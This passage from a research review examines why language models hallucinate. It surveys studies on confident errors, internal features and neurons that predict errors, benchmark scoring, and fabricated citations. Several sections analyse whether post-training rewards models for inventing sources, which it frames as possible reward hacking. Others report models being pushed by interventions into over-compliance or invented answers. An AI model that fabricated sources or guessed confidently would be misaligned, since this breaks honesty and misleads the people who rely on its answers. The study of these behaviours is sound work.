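| 1.0 | 44.1% / 12.4% | 49.5% / 10.8% |

At a temperature of 0.7, a common setting, about 70 percent of the errors recurred and the right answer appeared in only 6 or 7 percent of samples. At 1.0 the errors recurred less often, but mostly because the model gave other wrong or incoherent answers.

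The errors recurred less often than the definition of confidence implies. If the words in a four-word answer average 95 percent probability, sampling at temperature 1 should reproduce the answer about 81 percent of the time. Perhaps Huang and colleagues counted an error as recurring only if most of the ten samples repeated it. Whether or not that explains the difference, the right answer seldom appeared.

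Other changes at the time of use did little better. Huang and colleagues tried prompting the model to be cautious, asking it to review its answer, taking a majority vote among samples, and applying two methods based on the model's internal probabilities. None removed more than 8.3 percent of the confident errors, and some also spoiled many correct answers.

These results do not refute the generation account, because Huang and colleagues selected errors that chance was unlikely to have caused. By their main count, confident errors made up only about 5 to 16 percent of the post-trained models' wrong answers. The models spread their probability more widely on the remaining errors, so decoding could matter more there.

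### Errors about facts the model can state

A model may also get a question wrong even when it can state the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a test called TrapQA to find such cases. Its main part has 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, adds one fact that rules out one of them, and asks which scientist it describes. In a simplified example, the choice is between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the description says that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. A model that answers "Einstein" has followed the familiar association between Einstein and relativity and overlooked the word "not".

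Hu and colleagues also asked each model two separate questions to check whether it knew how the deciding fact applied to each scientist. The table shows how often the models chose the wrong scientist, how often they did so after passing both checks, and what share of all their errors those cases make up.

| Model and setting | Wrong overall | Wrong when both checks passed | Share of errors with both checks passed |
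|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, without reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
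| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53.0% |

Between 36 and 80 percent of the errors therefore concerned facts that the model could state when asked directly. A model can pass a check by guessing, so the true share may be lower. Gemini's results are also hard to compare with the others because Hu and colleagues used Gemini to write the questions.

Gaps in knowledge still contributed to errors. At the low setting, Claude was wrong on 19.0 percent of the questions for which it passed both checks and on 39.7 percent of the rest. When Hu and colleagues put full profiles of both scientists in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors. The models could compare facts given in the prompt but often failed when they had to recall the same facts themselves.

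Reasoning before answering helped Claude and DeepSeek most on facts they could already state. With more thinking, Claude's error rate fell from 19.0 to 2.6 percent on questions where it had passed both checks, and from 39.7 to 28.9 percent on the others. This fits the generation account well, because the additional text gives the model a chance to recall the deciding fact before it produces a name. But the effect was small in GPT-5.2, and Gemini did slightly worse with more thinking.

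Hu and colleagues trace the failures to pretraining. In their mathematical model, a prompt activates two competing associations, and the one more frequent in the training text tends to determine the output. For example, text about special relativity mentions Einstein far more often than it says that someone did not formulate the theory. If they are right, the generation account describes how the error happens, and the training account explains why the wrong association is so strong.

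Hu and colleagues' evidence for this origin is indirect. Their mathematical model assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two associations, which comes close to assuming the conclusion, and they did not measure frequencies in training data. If frequency alone mattered, models should favour the more famous scientist, but all of them erred less often when the wrong candidate was more famous. Hu and colleagues respond that the strength of a particular association, such as the one between a scientist and an award, matters more than fame. Testing that would require searchable training data.

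### Which errors a change of decoding can remove

Greedy decoding removes an error if the true continuation was already the most probable one. Akarlar's model named the capital of Kazakhstan correctly in 13 of 20 samples and incorrectly in 4, so greedy decoding would probably give the right answer every time. For Myanmar, it would probably give the wrong answer, Yangon, every time and lose the 3 correct answers in 20. Raising the temperature would produce the correct answer, Naypyidaw, more often. If these two answers were the only ones possible, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 would increase the share of correct answers from 15 to about 23 percent, but no temperature could increase it above half.

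Correcting errors like the Myanmar one requires changing the probabilities themselves, for example by having the model reason before it answers or by putting relevant text in the prompt. TrapQA shows that this can work without further training. It also shows that *s*, the probability that a model states a falsehood although it has the truth, can be far from zero. After passing both checks, the models still chose the wrong scientist in 2 to 34 percent of cases. The questions were designed as traps, so the rate may be much lower for everyday questions.

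A decoding procedure cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, but it can prevent a false answer by withholding it when several samples disagree, as in the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA. This works only if wrong answers vary more than right ones. Huang and colleagues tested a measure of disagreement that should be higher for a false answer than for a true one. Across pairs of one false and one true answer, it was higher for the false answer in 78 percent of pairs in base models but in only 51 percent in post-trained models, which is barely better than chance.

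## Evidence from inside the model

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) deny that transformers have the internal sign of likely error that the incentive account depends on. They conclude that no change in grading can cure hallucination. If they are right, the incentive account is mistaken about what models are, not just incomplete.

### The claim that models cannot represent their own ignorance

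They argue that a transformer has no mechanism for withholding output, so a model that guesses is not choosing to guess over staying silent. They add that its probabilities for the next word reflect patterns in text, not facts. "Socrates", "Plato" and "Athens" lie close together in a model's internal representation only because they often occur together. Where the text is sparse, the pattern is weaker, and the model continues it with something plausible. Nothing inside the model corresponds to "I do not know", and training can teach it to write those words only as a phrase that follows certain cues, so it will hallucinate wherever the cues are missing.

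The point about withholding output proves little, because a model that must always produce a next word can still produce "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that models can learn the phrase. The disagreement is about whether anything inside a model varies with its ignorance closely enough to trigger the phrase on questions it can't answer, and experiments can test that.

*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) tested models on questions about rivers in the United States, written from a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. Its "Licensing Oracle" is a program outside the model that compares each claim with the database and replaces unsupported claims with an abstention. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered 50.1 percent of the questions correctly on its own and 89.5 percent with retrieved passages. The system with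 the oracle scored 89.1 percent, gave no false answers to questions that the database could not support, and never abstained inappropriately. For comparison, the paper also tested a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned to write "I don't know", and only 56.7 percent of its abstentions counted as appropriate.

The oracle abstains when the database does not support a claim, and an abstention counts as appropriate under the same condition, so the oracle's perfect scores follow almost entirely from their definition. Even a claim the oracle approves could be false, because a language model supplied about 15 percent of the database's attributes. The definition of an appropriate abstention also makes Gemma's 56.7 percent hard to interpret. If Gemma abstains because it lacks a river's length, the abstention counts as inappropriate whenever the length is in the database. The figure therefore does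 not measure whether Gemma can detect when it lacks information.

Even with better measures, the experiment could not distinguish between the accounts, because the oracle stops falsehoods after the model has produced them. It removes both terms of h = g × a + (1 − g) × s, whether the falsehoods came from gaps in the data, a habit of guessing or slips in generation.

Ackermann and Emanuilov also write that hallucination persists when incentives encourage abstention, but they never varied a reward. They trained for abstention only by fine-tuning on examples, in a single run. Chen and colleagues did use a reward that favoured abstention over error, and it removed many of their model's wrong answers but few of its correct ones.

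Ackermann and Emanuilov had taken a milder position three months before their rebuttal. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), they already traced hallucination to the structure of transformers, using ideas from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. But they wrote that this view "complements rather than replaces" the usual explanations, which they regarded as correct about proximate causes. They listed post-training that rewards complete answers and penalizes refusals as one source of the pressure to answer, and they proposed research on training that rewards abstention. This diagnosis and remedy are the same as the incentive account's. The structural view conflicts with that account only if one also assumes that nothing inside a model correlates with its ignorance.

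### Signs of a familiar name

Researchers look for such a correlate with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to predict something, such as whether an answer will be wrong. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. An intervention, such as Akarlar's activation patching, can test whether the model does.

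*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) applies both methods to Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. It uses sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features out of thousands. Many of these features are active only on a recognizable kind of text.

Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. Some features were active almost only on known entities of all four types, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best "known" feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the best "unknown" feature to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The "unknown" features were also more active on titles of songs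 released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

To find out whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers boosted them. If x stands for the activations at the end of a name and d for the direction of a feature, boosting replaces x with

x + αd

where α sets the strength. With the "unknown" feature boosted, the smaller chat model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Boosting the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, though, it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, after the unmodified model had declined.

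These pushes were about twice the size of the activations themselves, so they show what the features can do rather than how much they normally do. Another intervention avoids this problem by altering the model's weights so that no part of it can write to the "unknown" direction. This made refusals fall sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The features also suggest how a model's recall depends on familiarity. Later parts of the network normally retrieve facts about a name by attending to it. Boosting the "unknown" feature made them attend to it less, even when the name was familiar.

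This evidence contradicts the claim that ignorance has no internal correlate. Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that the features register only how much text about a name the model has seen, which is a statistical fact and not knowledge of its own ignorance. They may be right, but the incentive account needs only a signal that usually accompanies ignorance, and having seen little text about a name usually does.

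The autoencoders were trained on the base model, so the features existed before post-training. Google's developers then included examples of refusal in Gemma 2's post-training, and the chat model's refusals depend on those features. Pretraining seems to have produced a signal that the model lacks knowledge, and post-training seems to have connected that signal to refusal.

In 2025, Anthropic found a related mechanism when it traced how features influence one another in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default because features for its role as an assistant activate features for "can't answer". Features for familiar names or known answers suppress the "can't answer" features. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* notes that this suppression sometimes happens when it should not. Anthropic's researchers caused such a failure by activating the familiarity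 features during a question about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognize. The model then no longer declined.

A mechanism like this could produce a common kind of hallucination, in which a name is familiar enough to switch off refusal but the model lacks the particular fact. Other pathways can then supply something plausible. When the model was asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan and a general pathway that promotes naming some sport both supported the answer "basketball". For a half-familiar athlete, the general pathway might be the main one left. However, Anthropic's researchers presented cases where their method worked, and it did not satisfactorily explain the model's behaviour on many other prompts.

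*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) extends this work to newer small models. Probes were better than the best prompt-only method at distinguishing wrong answers from refusals, by 16.3 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and 7.4 in Qwen3-1.7B. The 2.2-point advantage in Llama 3.2 3B was too small to distinguish from chance. The study found a single direction that could trigger the opening of a refusal in Gemma and Qwen, but no comparable direction for making things up. Making things up looked like the model's ordinary process of answering, carried out without the needed fact.

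These small models appear to answer by default, whereas Claude declines by default. The methods differ too much for a strict comparison. But all of these models share the transformer architecture, so if the contrast is real, the architecture does not determine a model's default, and developers can change it.

### Errors about familiar subjects

A model can recognize a name and still be wrong about the person. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for features that separate right answers from wrong ones when a model does not refuse. They measured each feature by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. The best feature in another small Gemma model scored 73 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. In ordinary text, it was active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a report that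 the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The feature helps predict errors, but a model that abstained whenever it was active would lose many correct answers.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggests why a better signal is hard to find. It separates associated hallucinations, which draw on what a model has learned about a subject, from those that have little connection to the subject. For example, a model would make an associated error if it gave a city where someone once worked as that person's birthplace. The study finds that associated errors resemble correct recall inside the model, because the model is using its knowledge of the subject in both cases.

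The researchers then fine-tuned models to refuse. They paired 1,000 unassociated hallucinations with refusals and left 1,000 correct answers unchanged. Afterwards, a Llama model refused 82 percent of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28 percent of those that had led to associated ones. Training directly on associated errors raised the second rate only to 33 percent. The activations for unassociated errors are similar enough for a model to learn one general response to them, whereas those for associated errors vary with the subject.

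A model's confidence is not a reliable sign that its answer is correct. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examined cases in which models hallucinate with high certainty even though other prompts show that they know the answer. In one setting, about 20 percent of hallucinations by Mistral, an open model, were above the study's certainty threshold. The pattern appeared with several measures of certainty, including how much the meaning of an answer varies between samples. It also appeared in larger models and in post-trained ones, and the researchers ruled out noise as the cause.

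These errors resemble the confident ones that Huang and colleagues sampled repeatedly, but here there is also evidence that the model could give the right answer in other circumstances. A gap in knowledge does not explain them, and telling the model to abstain when unsure would not prevent them, because by these measures it is not unsure.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

Features are combinations of many units. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), a Tsinghua University team unconnected with the KARL paper, tested whether individual units, called neurons, are associated with hallucination. They sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions from six open models. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered wrongly without abstaining. This excluded most errors due to unlucky sampling, so the study provides little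 evidence about that part of the generation account.

They then measured each neuron's contribution while the model wrote the words that contained the answer. The contribution is the size of the neuron's own output divided by the size of the whole layer's output:

contribution of neuron j = ‖hⱼ‖ / ‖h‖

The researchers trained a classifier to predict hallucination from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights, which they call H-Neurons, made up less than 0.1 percent of the total. The table compares this classifier's accuracy with that of one built from the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

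| Model | Trivia: random / H-Neurons | Biomedical questions: random / H-Neurons | Invented entities: random / H-Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.7% / 78.4% | 59.4% / 75.5% | 80.9% / 91.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 61.1% / 81.0% | 52.8% / 69.5% | 57.4% / 86.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.0% / 76.9% | 56.0% / 71.0% | 56.9% / 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2% / 83.6% | 61.8% / 72.0% | 58.2% / 95.9% |
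| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1% / 70.1% | 52.9% / 66.0% | 50.6% / 43.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4% / 82.7% | 66.9% / 74.3% | 69.6% / 96.7% |

The classifiers learned only from trivia, so their success on biomedical questions suggests that the signal is not specific to one subject. Llama-3.1-8B is a clear exception to the claim of robust detection, because its H-Neurons did worse than random neurons on invented entities such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap".

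#### Over-compliance and its origin

Gao and colleagues propose that these neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to put users' requests ahead of truth or safety. They multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3 and measured four kinds of compliance: accepting a false premise, such as that cats have feathers, following misleading information in the prompt, giving up a correct answer when the user objects, and obeying harmful instructions. Compliance generally rose with the factor, although not steadily in every model. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, the tendency to give in to objections rose and then fell.

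If guessing is one form of a general tendency to comply, the result fits the incentive account, in which a model answers when it should abstain. But the experiment did not test whether silencing the neurons reduces false answers to ordinary factual questions.

The neurons' history fits the training account better. When Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers from the post-trained models to the corresponding base models, the classifiers still predicted hallucination well above chance in all six. In most of the models, post-training had also changed the connections of H-Neurons less than those of other neurons. The researchers conclude that the neurons arise in pretraining, when the model learns to continue text fluently whether or not the continuation is true.

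This is good evidence that the signal exists before any grading of answers, but weaker evidence that grading has little effect on hallucination. Post-training could leave a neuron unchanged and still alter what activates it or how the rest of the network responds to it, much as Gemma 2's post-training appears to have attached refusal to existing features. The transfer test also shows only that the neurons predict errors in base models, not that they make base models compliant.

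#### Two attempts to repeat the result

Two follow-up studies in 2026 confirmed that small groups of neurons can predict errors but cast doubt on whether those neurons cause them. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) trained classifiers on six kinds of task in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.78 on the kind of task they were trained on and 0.56 on the others.

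This seems to conflict with the transfer from trivia to biomedicine, but different tasks may explain the different results. Several of Vaddi and Vaddi's tasks required classification rather than recall, such as judging the sentiment of financial news or finding vulnerabilities in code. A wrong label is not obviously a hallucination, and a classifier could predict errors on such a task by detecting a label that the model overuses. That would also explain why some classifiers did far worse than chance on a new task, such as one trained on code that scored 21 percent on moral judgements.

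Vaddi and Vaddi's intervention is stronger evidence against the causal claim. Completely silencing the neurons in three models raised the error rate by 0.19 percentage points, which is well within chance variation. Tripling the neurons' activity had a similarly small effect. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that the neurons mark hallucination but can't be used to control it, and they point out that the original study measured compliance instead of factual accuracy.

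Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, did find an effect from silencing neurons. They tested Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it on three sets of factual questions. In the ordinary Gemma model, hallucination detection worked well on trivia and biomedicine, with AUROCs of 81 and 97 percent, and less well on questions from a search engine, at 63 percent. Silencing nine neurons lowered the model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, a statistically significant difference.

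However, the change was a loss of accuracy, which does not show that the neurons cause falsehoods. The figure for random neurons from the same layers was 48.2 percent, so only about one percentage point is specific to the selected neurons. Cavus and colleagues also counted refusals as incorrect. Some of the loss could therefore be extra refusals, as the over-compliance hypothesis would predict, but accuracy alone cannot show this.

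They also found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected across the three question sets had activity that closely matched that of at least one neuron outside the selection, so the selected neurons are not a unique location for hallucination. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty in the classifier keeps one and discards the others almost arbitrarily. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave only partly overlapping groups, and no neuron appeared in the groups for all three question sets. Yet a classifier trained on one question set predicted errors on the others. The information seems to be spread over many neurons, which may be why silencing a few of them has so little effect.

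### What a partial signal means for the three accounts

The quality of the signal limits what the incentive account's remedy, better grading, can achieve. Suppose a model produces 50 associated and 50 unassociated hallucinations, and training makes it refuse at the rates found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. It would then avoid 41 of the unassociated errors but only 14 of the associated ones, and 36 of the 45 remaining errors would concern subjects the model knows something about. The proportions in real use may differ considerably, and rewards may teach a model more than fine-tuning on refusals does. Still, grading should work best on obscure or invented subjects and worst on plausible mistakes about familiar ones.

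This evidence supports the training account most, because both the features and the neurons are present in base models. But it does not show that post-training is unimportant, because the same "unknown" feature could lead to an invented answer in one model and a refusal in another, depending on how developers post-trained each model.

High-certainty errors about known facts add to the evidence from TrapQA, but random sampling, one part of the generation account, doesn't explain them because they are too stable. Another part, commitment to earlier words, doesn't explain why a model starts to answer at all, because Ferrando and colleagues changed whether a model answered by altering its activations before it had written a word. In Qwen3-1.7B, an intervention that made every response open like a refusal produced a complete refusal only about a third of the time. The other responses went back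 to answering the question, so at least in that model, the first word did not determine whether it refused.

The structural argument still holds in a narrower form. The internal signals found so far show whether a model is familiar with a subject much more reliably than they show whether a particular statement is true. A model may therefore have no internal signal that its answer about a familiar subject is false, and preventing such errors may require a source outside the model.

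## Comparisons of training stages and released models

The singleton theorem does not easily explain invented references, because the titles of published works usually appear in many places. Under the incentive account, a model could learn to invent references if post-training favours answers that look well sourced and nobody checks the sources. The best test would be to retrain a model with a different reward. Comparing versions of the same model from successive stages of training would take less compute.

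### Invented citations before and after post-training

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used such a comparison to separate inability from incentive. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model, so the results could not influence the choice of hypothesis.

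The study has 900 questions about US federal case law, science and medicine. In each field, 100 questions are about well-known works, 100 are about real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and 100 are about works that do not exist. Naboulsi searched several databases to make sure that no real work closely resembled the nonexistent ones.

A model is unlikely to remember an obscure work and cannot remember a nonexistent one, so it is about equally unable to cite either correctly, though only the obscure work has a correct citation. Naboulsi reasoned that a model should behave similarly in both cases if it fabricates only because it can't recall the source, but might not if training has pushed it towards well-sourced answers. The registered prediction was that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure works, where the incentive to make up a citation seemed strongest.

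Naboulsi tested twelve checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, four each from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The four were the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, a version then trained on preferences with DPO, and the final release. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, with greedy decoding. A response counted as a fabrication if at least one of its citations was invented, and a response without citations did not count.

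For obscure works, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8 percent in the base models to 56.7 percent in the final models. The base models seldom cite anything, as the table of responses with at least one citation shows, so their low rate does not mean that their citations are reliable.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
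| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the rise in fabrication came with fine-tuning. Compared with the base models, the odds of a fabrication were about 10 times as high after fine-tuning and 17 times as high after DPO, and the final stage did not raise them further. Fine-tuning trains models on example answers, so the training account explains the largest increase, and the incentive account explains at most the smaller increase that came with DPO. "The Alignment Paradox", by contrast, found that confident errors kept increasing through every later stage.

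#### The effect of asking for sources

Naboulsi's clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. One prompt asked the question neutrally, and another also requested at least two citations.

| Checkpoints | Fabrication, neutral prompt | Fabrication, citations requested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

When asked for citations, post-trained models fabricated more and base models fabricated less, and the two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the difference fell to 41.5 points. The rise in post-trained models hardly changed, but the fall in base models nearly disappeared because the base version of Qwen2.5-72B also fabricated more when asked for citations. Naboulsi could not explain why this model did so.

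A request for citations might lead to a longer answer, with more room for invented sources, so a third prompt asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. The post-trained models fabricated sources in about 45 percent of these responses, compared with about 74 percent when the prompt requested citations, so length explains only part of the increase. The gap between the two prompts was 28.4 percentage points, but 12.6 under the checking procedure that Naboulsi originally registered, which missed more fabrications.

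The number of citations also matters, because a response with more citations has more chances to include a fake one. In the larger set of checkpoints, adjusting for the number of citations reduced the odds ratio between base and post-trained models from 6.75 to 2.28, where 1 would mean no difference. The adjustment can't cleanly separate the effect of post-training from the effect of citation count, since the request itself makes post-trained models cite more.

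The fourth prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing. Across all twelve checkpoints, 31.9 percent of responses to it contained a citation, compared with 66.6 percent when the prompt only asked for citations.

#### The missing pattern and the rival explanation

The predicted pattern did not appear. Fabrication rose about as steeply for obscure works as for well-known ones, the comparison group in the registered test. The study had only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with twelve checkpoints, and an 83 percent chance with fifteen. With fifteen, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

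Fabrication rose less steeply for nonexistent works than for either kind of real work. This difference may not support the original reasoning, which contrasted obscure works with nonexistent ones, because fabrication about nonexistent works was already common at the start and had less room to rise. Naboulsi did not test whether that explains the difference.

The missing pattern is evidence against a specific hypothesis about temptation, not against the incentive account as a whole. Binary grading rewards a guess wherever a model lacks the answer, so we would expect a general rise in fabrication if the incentive account were right.

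Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". The main rival explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions better. A model trained to follow instructions will give two sources when told to, whether or not it knows any. The control for length does not rule this out. The two explanations also partly overlap, because developers teach models to follow instructions partly by rewarding responses that people prefer. If those people do not check citations, following instructions and exploiting the reward lead to the same behaviour. An experiment to separate the explanations would have to change the reward for unchecked citations during training, much as Wei and colleagues changed the reward for abstaining.

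Naboulsi showed that a crude grader would favour the post-trained models. The grader, a simple preference model given only the number and appearance of citations, scored the final OLMo 2 model's response higher than the base model's in 86 percent of pairs. When both responses had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52 percent, so the preference was almost entirely for more citations. But no developer is known to have used this grader, and real reward models may check more than the number of citations.

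Naboulsi also looked for the internal sign of error that the incentive account requires. A probe trained on the activations of the post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model distinguished invented from real citations on new questions with an AUROC of 89 percent. A probe trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance at this task. The first result suggests that the model's activations contained information that could help it abstain from giving fake citations.

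The absolute fabrication rates are less reliable than the differences between them. A language model with web access judged most of the citations, and partway through the study it became more likely to label a citation fabricated. In a sample that only Naboulsi checked by hand, the full procedure caught 78 percent of the fabrications, and 78 percent of the citations it flagged were fabricated.

### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

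In an older comparison of training stages, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after reinforcement learning than before. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts as evidence that post-training can move a model away from the probabilities it learned in pretraining.

Both versions of GPT-4 had to choose A, B, C or D and could not abstain, so the charts do not show that reinforcement learning taught the model to guess. The loss of calibration may also be harmless, since Kalai and colleagues' theorem implies that a model that avoids hallucination must be poorly calibrated in one sense.

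Calibration scores on newer tests have a similar weakness. Models taking Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also report their confidence in each answer, and in 2025 most had calibration errors above 70 percent. But Kalai and colleagues point out that a model giving only false answers would have no calibration error if it reported zero confidence in each one. A model that was always right but reported zero confidence would have the worst possible calibration.

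### How popular benchmarks grade abstention

Benchmarks can explain why released models guess only if they reward guessing and developers let the scores influence the models they build. The first condition is easy to check, and Kalai and colleagues did so in 2025 for ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards.

| Benchmark | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the right option | None |
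| BIG-Bench Hard | Choosing the right option or matching the answer exactly | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | Giving an answer equivalent to the reference | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Choosing the right option or matching the reference | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions about the form of a text | None |
| SWE-bench | Writing code that passes tests | None |
| WildBench | Receiving a high rating from a language model | Partial |

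Even WildBench may favour guessing. Its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer containing a falsehood.

The survey establishes that binary grading was the norm, but not all ten benchmarks are equally relevant to hallucination. A program that fails its SWE-bench tests need not involve a false statement about the world, and a multiple-choice test with no option to abstain requires an answer. These benchmarks would encourage models to invent birthdays only if the habit of always answering spread from these tasks to factual questions.

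There is less evidence for the second condition. Companies do pay attention to the scores. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro included results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on many of the same tests. Kalai and colleagues write in OpenAI's post for general readers that accuracy scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. Three of the paper's four authors have worked at OpenAI, so they may know this from experience. However, neither the post nor the paper describes a case in which a company rejected a more cautious model because of its score.

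### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

Accuracy can hide a difference in how often models hallucinate, as OpenAI's o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini illustrate. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, first without mentioning the scoring and then using an open rubric to tell the models that errors carried no penalty.

| Model | Scoring in the prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
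| o4-mini | Unstated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Unstated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | No penalty for errors | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | No penalty for errors | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt did not state the scoring, o4-mini was more accurate than the other model but gave more than three times as many false answers. When the prompt encouraged guessing, the two models produced nearly the same results. So they had about the same knowledge, and nearly all of the difference in false answers came from how often they answered.

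GPT-5-mini also chose fairly well when to abstain. Without encouragement to guess, it answered about 37 percent of the questions. If it had picked these at random, it would have got about 8 percent of all questions right, but it got 16 percent. Its share of correct answers was 5.8 percentage points lower than when it was encouraged to guess, and its share of wrong answers was 55.9 points lower.

This is good evidence that willingness to answer can vary greatly while knowledge stays about the same. It is weaker evidence that companies select for guessing, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA. Other benchmarks may have favoured the newer model, or OpenAI may have valued its lower error rate.

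### Late-2026 models on a test that penalizes errors

In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. It counts wrong answers against a model. The main score ranges from −100 to 100 and is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstentions count as zero.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) initially reported that only three models scored above zero, while the rest were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed mainly to its accuracy rather than caution.

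The benchmark also reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / all responses that are not correct

This is roughly the probability that the model gives a wrong answer when it does not give the right one, not the share of its answers that are false. If slips in generation are rare, it approximates *a* in the earlier formula, the quantity that the incentive account is about.

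Models released around the same time differed widely on this measure. In June 2026, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* listed rates from Artificial Analysis of 94 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 48 percent for Claude Fable 5, 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28 percent for GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model that spring, 57 percent according to Artificial Analysis. Its 86 percent rate applies to the other 43 percent of its responses, so about 37 percent of all its responses were wrong. Developers pretrain all of these models to predict text, so pretraining alone does not determine how often the finished model guesses.

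By autumn, the scores had risen sharply. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* in September with a net score of 44. Its accuracy was no higher than 65 percent, so at most about 21 percent of its responses were wrong. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced some of the questions. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This version is harder for most models because it omits questions that nearly all of them had answered correctly.

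We can use the published scores to estimate how two of the leading models reached their results. The figures below are rounded, and we calculated those marked "about" from the others.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 | about 69% |

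Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model tested, so it would rank first under binary grading. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks higher under the net score because it gave far fewer wrong answers. The scoring rule therefore still changes the ranking among some of the strongest models of late 2026.

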